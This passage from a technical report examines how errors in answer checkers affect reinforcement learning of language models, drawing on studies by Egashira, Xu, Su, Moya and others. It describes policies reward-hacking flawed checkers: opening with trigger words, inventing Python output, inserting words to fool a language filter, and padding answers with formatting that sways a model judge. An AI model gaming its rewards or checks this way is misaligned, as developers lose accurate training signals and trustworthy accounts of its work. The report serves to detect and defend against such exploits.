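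A margin of 10% is far looser than any sensible mathematics checker would allow, but a realistic margin also did harm in a further test. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions. The larger margins made its accuracy collapse, and a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which ModelScope's module uses, made it plateau. At that tolerance, the module accepts 1044 when the correct sum is 1043.9201. The same tolerance would do no harm on problems with small whole-number answers.

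#### Collapse

When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly, so accuracy levelled off. When it instead accepted any response containing "python", the models began to write Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up the output. One model gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The checker rewarded these responses too, and the models stopped doing arithmetic.

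The policies had learned a whole way of answering that usually comes with the word, and the word itself was harmless.

#### What decides between them

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with *conditional advantage*. They take all the untrained model's responses that contain a phrase, compute each one's advantage using the true rewards, and average the results. A positive value means responses with the phrase are correct more often than other responses to the same problems.

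They then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. These four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of untrained responses that contain it | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
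| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompany good answers spread through the responses until the checker accepts nearly everything, and training plateaus. A common phrase that accompanies bad answers can make training collapse, as happened with "reason step by", where the model ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer phrase of this kind can disappear before it does any harm, because rewarding correct answers makes responses that contain it less likely.

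The initial error rate therefore matters, but it doesn't predict the outcome on its own. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but one left the policy with 68% accuracy and the other with 2%. Egashira and colleagues also found a case where fewer initial errors did more harm. They changed the checker that accepts approximate answers so that its margin covered only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided margin teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

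An unreliable trigger does less damage. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. This fits the distinction between random and systematic errors, since a trigger that works half the time earns the policy less reward.

The main results held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, although Egashira and colleagues trained the large model for only 250 steps. When they switched to the perfect checker on every tenth step, the plateaus became delays, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

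### Is strictness the safer error?

In the main table, systematic false negatives lowered scores by at most 9 points, while systematic false positives lowered them by at least 16. This difference favors rejecting ambiguous outputs, but it may not justify always doing so.

The comparison isn't quite fair to lenient checkers. The planted false negatives resemble real parser faults, such as failing to read one kind of formatting, but most of the planted false positives are much cruder than a lenient parser's errors. For example, a checker that deletes a degree sign before comparing numbers doesn't give the policy a phrase that earns the reward on every problem. The results apply better to rules such as "accept if any listed answer matches", which a policy can exploit on any problem.

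The conclusion also depends on what the policy can do about a rejection.

#### The policy must be able to find an accepted form

A policy learns to avoid false negatives only if some of its correct answers pass the checker. In Egashira and colleagues' setup, a full run produces 128,000 responses. If one response in a thousand is both correct and in an accepted form, the policy at first earns a reward about once every four steps and can learn from it. If only one in a million is, the policy will probably never earn a reward. Rad and colleagues' formula likewise predicts no change when the chance of a correct response is zero.

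The planted errors were easy to avoid partly because they involved familiar output. Qwen had learned Chinese before this training, and Egashira and colleagues chose `\[` because it was common in responses from models trained with a perfect checker. A requirement to use an unfamiliar tag could be much harder to meet.

#### Some rejections leave no way out

The policy can't adapt if the checker rejects every correct answer to a whole class of problems. For example, a parser that can't read sets would reject {1, 2} however the policy wrote it. Every response to such a problem earns 0, so the group gives no gradient. Egashira and colleagues conclude that training on such a domain can at best plateau, but they infer this from how the algorithm works and didn't test it. In a mixed dataset, the policy might still get better at these problems by training on other problems, but the checker wouldn't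 reward the improvement.

Giving these problems a reward of 0 also wastes computing power, and a developer who watches only the average reward may mistake them for problems the policy can't solve.

#### The policy may satisfy the rule in an odd way

Qwen evaded the ban on English by answering in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-identification program to stop classifying the response as English. Both models' accuracy rose, but a person who asked a question in English would be unlikely to want either kind of answer. OLMo also exploited a loophole in a strict rule, because the checker's test of the answer's form also made errors.

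Less extreme cases occur with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that policies have learned to append a box to satisfy Math-Verify. Adding the box is harmless if it contains the answer, and is usually what the developer wanted.

#### Strict and lenient errors can interact

Real checkers make both kinds of error at once. Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with the rule that accepts any response containing "Certainly", and gave the rejection priority when both applied. Qwen only learned more slowly, because the ban protected it from the false positive: it answered in Chinese, where the English word was of little use. The ban did not protect OLMo, which collapsed completely. With the milder rule against `\[`, adding false negatives made little difference to the effect of the false positives.

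### How far the results hold elsewhere

Egashira and colleagues planted all of these errors in one arithmetic task, and they list code, formal proofs and rubric-based rewards as domains still to test. In an October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi apply the distinction between random and systematic errors from this controlled study to the 58 studies they review. They conclude that the distinction resolves most of the apparent contradictions in the literature, though the studies differ in many ways besides the type of error.

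Similar collapses happen in ordinary training, mostly when a language model is the judge. In one study in the survey, 94% of a policy's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Natural errors in rule-based checks have had milder effects, as Zhang found with leaky Python tests.

Ordinary false negatives seem to do more than delay learning. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with a rule-based checker averaged 51.82, compared with 54.46 when TinyV recovered some of the wrongly rejected answers. The gap persisted to the end of training and is about as large as the gains Huang and colleagues measured with their hybrid checker.

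There is more disagreement about random errors. Lv and colleagues, whose results appear in the survey, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a training set, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

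Plesner and colleagues found that how errors fall within a group also matters. Flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping just 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher (0.8 instead of 0.7). They concluded that an imperfect checker is good enough, but warned, in a passage that Zhang quotes, that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases."

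The largest losses from random errors, up to 30.7 points, come from a study by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points, so the training setup caused part of the damage. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some kinds of noise hurt Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo3-7B much more than the Qwen models tested alongside them, so the literature may understate how much checker errors harm other models.

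## Reducing false rejections without opening new loopholes

Exploitable false positives can damage training more than false rejections do, so a fix for false rejections is worth making only if it lets few wrong answers through.

| Remedy | Correct answers that it recovers | Wrong answers that it can let in | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a normalisation rule | Those that differ from the reference only in spacing, punctuation or markup | None, if the deleted difference never carries meaning | Developer time |
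| State the answer format in the prompt | Those with a missing box, an unexpected unit or another notation | None | Works only if the model follows the instruction |
| Use only problems with short answers | Nearly all those that a parser would misread | A few more lucky matches | Removes whole kinds of problem from training |
| Recheck rejected answers with a model | Equivalent forms and answers in words | Any that the model wrongly accepts | Computing time, and a new target for the policy to exploit |

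### Better rules and prompts

NVIDIA advises developers to normalise only the differences defined as irrelevant in the task. If an answer has several acceptable wordings, the developer can store them with the reference answer. For example, a question whose answer is "north" could also list "due north" without affecting how other questions are checked.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected into seven groups and 31 smaller categories. Some differences are pure formatting, such as ∞ for +∞ at the end of an interval, and a rule can safely remove them on every problem. Others, such as 85.71 for 600/7 or 1.3% for 1.27%, are correct only if the question allows rounding. The list also includes x¹, x² for x₁, x₂, but a rule that treated these as equal would fail to distinguish powers from labels. Turning the whole list into normalisation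 rules would therefore create many false positives.

A clearer prompt can settle such cases in advance. If the marble question asks for "an exact fraction in lowest terms, in a single box", it rules out 12/36 and 0.333 before the policy answers. The checker stays the same, so this adds no false positives. In one case, rephrasing the prompt raised a small model's strict score on GSM8K by 43 points before any training.

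The format should be one that the model already uses, which the "Answer:" line was not for Qwen3-8B.

### Problems with one short answer

DAPO also changed the problems. It selected problems with whole-number answers and converted other answers to whole numbers, which a program can parse and compare with little risk of error.

Suppose the answer to a geometry problem is (3 + √5)/2. The developer can state that the answer has the form (a + √b)/c and ask for a + b + c, which is 10. The checker then doesn't need to read roots or fractions.

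The converted question reveals the form of the answer, and finding that form may have been part of the difficulty. The wrong answer (5 + √3)/2 also gives 10, so the checker now accepts a mistake it would have rejected before. The expression (6 + √20)/4 equals the original answer but gives 30, so the question must also ask for the simplest form.

Some problems have no natural whole-number version, such as proofs, explanations, and questions that ask for a general formula or an answer in words. One question of the last kind asks whether a stopped clock or a clock that is one minute slow shows the correct time more often. Xu and colleagues note that developers often exclude problems whose answers contain ordinary language or complicated LaTeX.

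Their experiments give some evidence that training only on problems with easy-to-check answers makes models worse at questions with hard-to-check ones. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, whose answers are easy to check, and trained other copies on 5,000 harder-to-check problems from Big-Math, using the same rule-based checker for rewards. On HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of about 250 questions with hard-to-check answers, the copies trained on DeepScaleR scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower than those trained on Big-Math. On the other three benchmarks, they averaged 1.6 points lower for one model and 1.6 points higher for the other.

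The gap is only a rough estimate of how much worse a policy does without training on such problems, because the two datasets differ in more than the form of their answers and half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math.

### A second check on rejected answers

A developer can also keep the difficult problems and have a language model recheck every rejected answer, as in Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker.

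This arrangement can only add acceptances. If the model rejects a correct answer, the response gets 0, as it would have under the rules alone. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the response earns a reward it would not otherwise have received. The second check can therefore add only false positives, and it can't correct those already produced by the rules.

The value of the second check depends on what share of the rejected answers are correct. Suppose it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. In the hypothetical example at the start of this report, the strict checker rejected 60 correct answers and 396 wrong ones. The second check would recover 48 of the correct answers and let in about 20 wrong ones. On the harder problems, where the strict checker rejected 10 correct answers and 891 wrong ones, the second check would recover 8 and let in about 45.

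More generally, if a share s of the rejected answers is correct and the second check accepts correct and wrong ones at rates t and f, the share of its acceptances that are correct is

s · t / (s · t + (1 − s) · f)

With the same rates, this is 91% if 38.5% of the rejected answers are correct, as Xu and colleagues found on Big-Math. It is only 55% if 7% are correct, as Huang and colleagues' data suggest for Math-Verify on DeepscaleR. A second check that helps on one dataset can therefore do harm on another.

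#### Counting false rejections on Big-Math

Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times, and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed the check. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged each rejected answer. Both considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

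The paper's abstract describes the false rejections as over 38% of the model's responses, but they were over 38% of the rejected responses. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or a million responses, so the false rejections were under 9% of the total.

The labels seem reliable. The researchers reviewed 200 of the labeled false rejections by hand and found one error. The count probably leaves out some false rejections because both judges had to agree, but the judges also accepted rounded answers that might be wrong under a stricter reading of the question.

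Differences in language were the most common cause of false rejections, particularly where the reference or the model's answer contained words. Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as an inequality in place of an interval. Better normalisation could recover many of the correct answers rejected for formatting, but rules handle answers in words poorly, which is the main argument for using a model as the checker.

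Xu and colleagues also examined the errors during training. Early on, the rule-based checker rejected all eight responses in about 50% of groups, while the language-model judges rejected all eight in only 35%. So in about 15% of groups, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

These runs used problems that other models had rarely passed. Filtering this way can select problems that look hard only because the checker rejects correct answers to them. Developers who filter for difficulty should check why the pass rate is low.

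#### Training the small model

Asking two large models to judge every rejected answer would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller one, TinyV. They began with the labelled answers from Big-Math. For variety, they asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to rewrite correct answers in forms that a rule-based checker might reject, such as different LaTeX or a decimal approximation, and had language models check the results.

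This produced 638,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a label. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 of them, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones, to create TinyV. The model reads the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and replies "True" or "False".

Another version, TinyV-Think, writes a short analysis before its verdict. Policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but training took 53.7 hours with TinyV-Think and 18.7 hours with TinyV. Compared with the rules alone, TinyV added about 6% to the time for each training step.

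#### What training gained

The researchers trained two policies using GRPO on 5,000 Big-Math problems, one with Prime Verifier alone and the other with TinyV as a second check. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Policy and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
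| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points come mostly from HardVerify-Math. Without it, they shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The largest gain on the other benchmarks is 4.8 points on the AMC, or about four questions.

The experiment also favours TinyV. The researchers chose training problems where false rejections had occurred, and built HardVerify-Math from questions where Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. The gains might be much smaller on a dataset with few such problems.

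The scoring makes the comparison harder to interpret. A language model scored HardVerify-Math, and language models had also labelled TinyV's training data. If these models share a bias, a policy trained with TinyV could score higher by producing answers that the bias favors. On the other three benchmarks, Prime Verifier scored the answers, so it may have rejected correct answers in forms that TinyV had rewarded.

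Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepted wrong answers during training. The steady benchmark scores suggest that the policies learned no severe exploit in these runs. But the wrong answers in TinyV's training data were a model's failed attempts to solve the problems, not outputs of a policy trained against TinyV. Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker had also looked accurate before a policy learned to exploit it.

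#### When formatting sways the judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a language-model judge that rewarded presentation. The judge was the main source of reward in the affected run, so the case is only an analogy for a judge used as a second check.

Su's project included 16 training runs, covering four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B earned a reward when GPT-4o judged that its answer to a general-knowledge question matched the reference. After about 400 steps, its judged accuracy rose sharply, even on factual questions it had not trained on. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers to those questions correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections titled "Key context".

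Repeating the judgement wouldn't have exposed the error, because it was systematic. When GPT-4o scored the same answers five times, the standard deviation of the result was less than one percentage point. Averaging several verdicts from the same judge would therefore have preserved the error. Comparing the accepted answers with the reference text revealed it immediately.

Su also had GPT-4o add structure to responses from models that hadn't learned the trick, without changing their answers. Their judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points, or by 12 to 17 points when GPT-5 did the reformatting. This supports the explanation that the judge is biased towards formatted text, although a stronger model might also have added more correct information to the responses.

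TinyV is less vulnerable to this exploit because it receives only the contents of the box, not the whole response. But the policy controls what goes in the box. A developer can limit the risk by capping the length of the answer and not sending TinyV any box that contains several answers or a sentence addressed to the judge.

Su replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one that asked only whether the two answers were equivalent, and didn't see the problem again. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since only one of the original 16 runs had shown the problem.

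### Testing the boundary

Before loosening a rule, a developer can write down answers that the new rule should accept and similar ones that it should still reject. NVIDIA recommends testing a standard correct answer, a valid alternative and a near miss, and says the cases near the boundary matter most.

When a checker is changed to accept a valid variant, it helps to also test a near miss, meaning a wrong answer that the same change might let through. The variants below are adapted from examples in *TinyV*, and the near misses are invented.

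| Change to test | Reference | Should accept | Should reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the order of solutions | (6, 3), (9, 3) | (9, 3), (6, 3) | (3, 6), (3, 9) |
| Remove variable names | −3, 0, for b and c | b = −3, c = 0 | c = −3, b = 0 |
| Read a decimal comma | 3.14 | 3,14 | 314 |
| Allow for rounding | 6.46 | 84/13 | 6.45 |

Each near miss catches a plausible shortcut. A rule that sorts all the numbers in an answer would treat (3, 6) as (6, 3). Deleting variable names would make "c = −3, b = 0" match the reference. Deleting all punctuation would make "3.14", "3,14" and "314" identical.

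The last row tests the size of the tolerance. The relative difference between 84/13 and 6.46 is about 0.00024, so a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ rejects this correct answer. A tolerance of 10⁻³ accepts it and still rejects 6.45, but a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻³ accepts both.

The test set also needs malformed responses and responses with several final answers. For the triangle problem, a strict checker with sensible normalisation might have these expected results:

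| End of the response | Reward | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{62^\circ}` | 1 | Correct |
| `\boxed{118}` | 0 | Wrong answer |
| "The third angle is 62", with no box | 0 | No answer in the required place |
| `\boxed{62`, cut off by the token limit | 0 | Incomplete answer |
| `\boxed{\frac{62}{}}` | 0 | Parser failure |
| `\boxed{118}` or `\boxed{62}` | 0 | Conflicting answers |
| `\boxed{62}`, then `\boxed{62.0}` | 1 | Correct |
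| Empty response | 0 | No answer in the required place |

A contract matrix like Xin's can record which variants to test when a checker handles many kinds of answer. The developer should run the tests on the complete checker, because two rules that are each safe alone can fail when combined. For example, removing variable names and then ignoring order makes "b = 0, c = −3" match the reference −3, 0.

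A fixed test set covers only errors that someone has thought of. During training, the policy will write answers that the set doesn't cover, so developers need to add new cases as they find them.

### Recording why an answer failed

Six of the eight responses in the last table earn 0, for five different reasons, so the reward alone doesn't show why a response failed. NVIDIA's sample code also returns the extracted answer and whether extraction succeeded. The guidance tells developers to treat a parser failure separately from a readable answer that doesn't match the reference.

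Suppose two training runs both reward 40% of responses. In the first, 55% of responses contain a readable wrong answer and 5% cause parser failures. In the second, the shares are 20% and 40%. The two runs would look the same in a log that contains only rewards, but the first policy needs to get better at mathematics, while the developer of the second should look at the parser first.

If parser failures suddenly increase, the policy may have adopted a new notation, or it may be writing unreadable answers to avoid a penalty for wrong ones. If the second check starts accepting many more answers while the rules accept no more than before, the policy may have found an exploit. Reading a few dozen responses should help distinguish these explanations.

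Separate records also give the developer more options. The training code can leave unreadable answers out of the update, or the developer can send parser failures to the second check but not answers that the rules have parsed and found unequal. Restricting the second check in this way gives the policy fewer opportunities to exploit it, but it will miss some correct answers, such as 84/13 for 6.46.

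### Auditing accepted answers

These records show why the checker rejected an answer, but the proof by Moya and colleagues implies that they can't show which accepted answers are wrong. Given the same random choices, the checker returns the same verdicts whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so the policy receives the same updates and produces the same responses. Any alarm based only on the records therefore goes off in both cases or in neither.

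Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell which ones from the record, because the record is consistent with any accepted answer being correct or wrong. An adjustment to training based only on the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct answers, because the same adjustment would have the opposite effect if the correct and wrong answers swapped roles.

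These results rule out a guarantee, but an informed guess is still possible. For example, someone who knows that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees can often spot a wrong answer, because they have information beyond the checker's verdicts.

#### A correction based on audits

An audit supplies this missing information by finding out whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to change the training update. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, then

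P(accepted) = P(correct) + P(accepted but wrong)

Let g be the direction that raises the probability of acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest, estimated from the audits. Subtracting h from the update discourages the errors. But it may also discourage correct answers, because the policy uses the same parameters for both. The *projected* correction therefore removes the part of h that lies along g:

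new direction = g − λ · (h − ((g · h)/(g · g)) · g)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. The remaining part doesn't affect how fast acceptance grows at that moment, so if it slows the growth of accepted errors, it must speed up the growth of accepted correct answers by the same amount.

The guarantee depends on audits that cover the errors well enough and a correction strong enough to overcome the pressure from the reward. It also assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a limited sample of responses.

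#### The language-model experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, followed by six digits to convert. The correct answer had 12 digits, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt also contained a false hint with the correct last two digits and at least one error before them, so a model could earn the reward by copying the hint.

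The checker required exactly one final answer, on the last line and in the right format, but this didn't block the exploit.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with and without corrections. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
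|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

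When trained using GRPO without audits, the model learned to copy the hint. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses was enough for it to learn to solve the task instead. This required an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing every accepted response.

The simpler correction, which works much like a penalty for each audited error, ended slightly ahead of the projected version at every audit rate. But the projected version learned faster. With full auditing, it reached 85.0% accuracy on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

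This was an easy test for audits because the model could already solve some of the problems, there was one obvious exploit, and a program supplied perfect labels. Larger runs would also need many more audits. Each run in Egashira and colleagues' experiments produced 128,000 responses, so auditing a quarter of the accepted ones could require up to 32,000 labels. A developer would probably have to use another language model to produce most of these labels, and that model's errors would weaken the correction.

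#### When the checker also rejects correct answers

The assumption of no false negatives matters for strict checkers, which make mostly that kind of error. With false negatives, the probability of a correct answer has another term:

P(correct) = P(accepted) − P(accepted but wrong) + P(correct but rejected)

Reducing accepted errors no longer guarantees more correct answers, because the last term could shrink too. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee would then need a further condition. Their results about the limits of the checker's record still hold.

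Audits of accepted answers also can't reveal false rejections. To estimate the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections, a developer has to sample rejected answers too, as Xu and colleagues did on Big-Math.

Detecting a problem takes far fewer audits than correcting it. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. A developer who uses a second check should separately sample the answers that check accepts. Otherwise, most of the sample will probably be answers that the rules accepted, and few audits will go to the answers most likely to be wrong.
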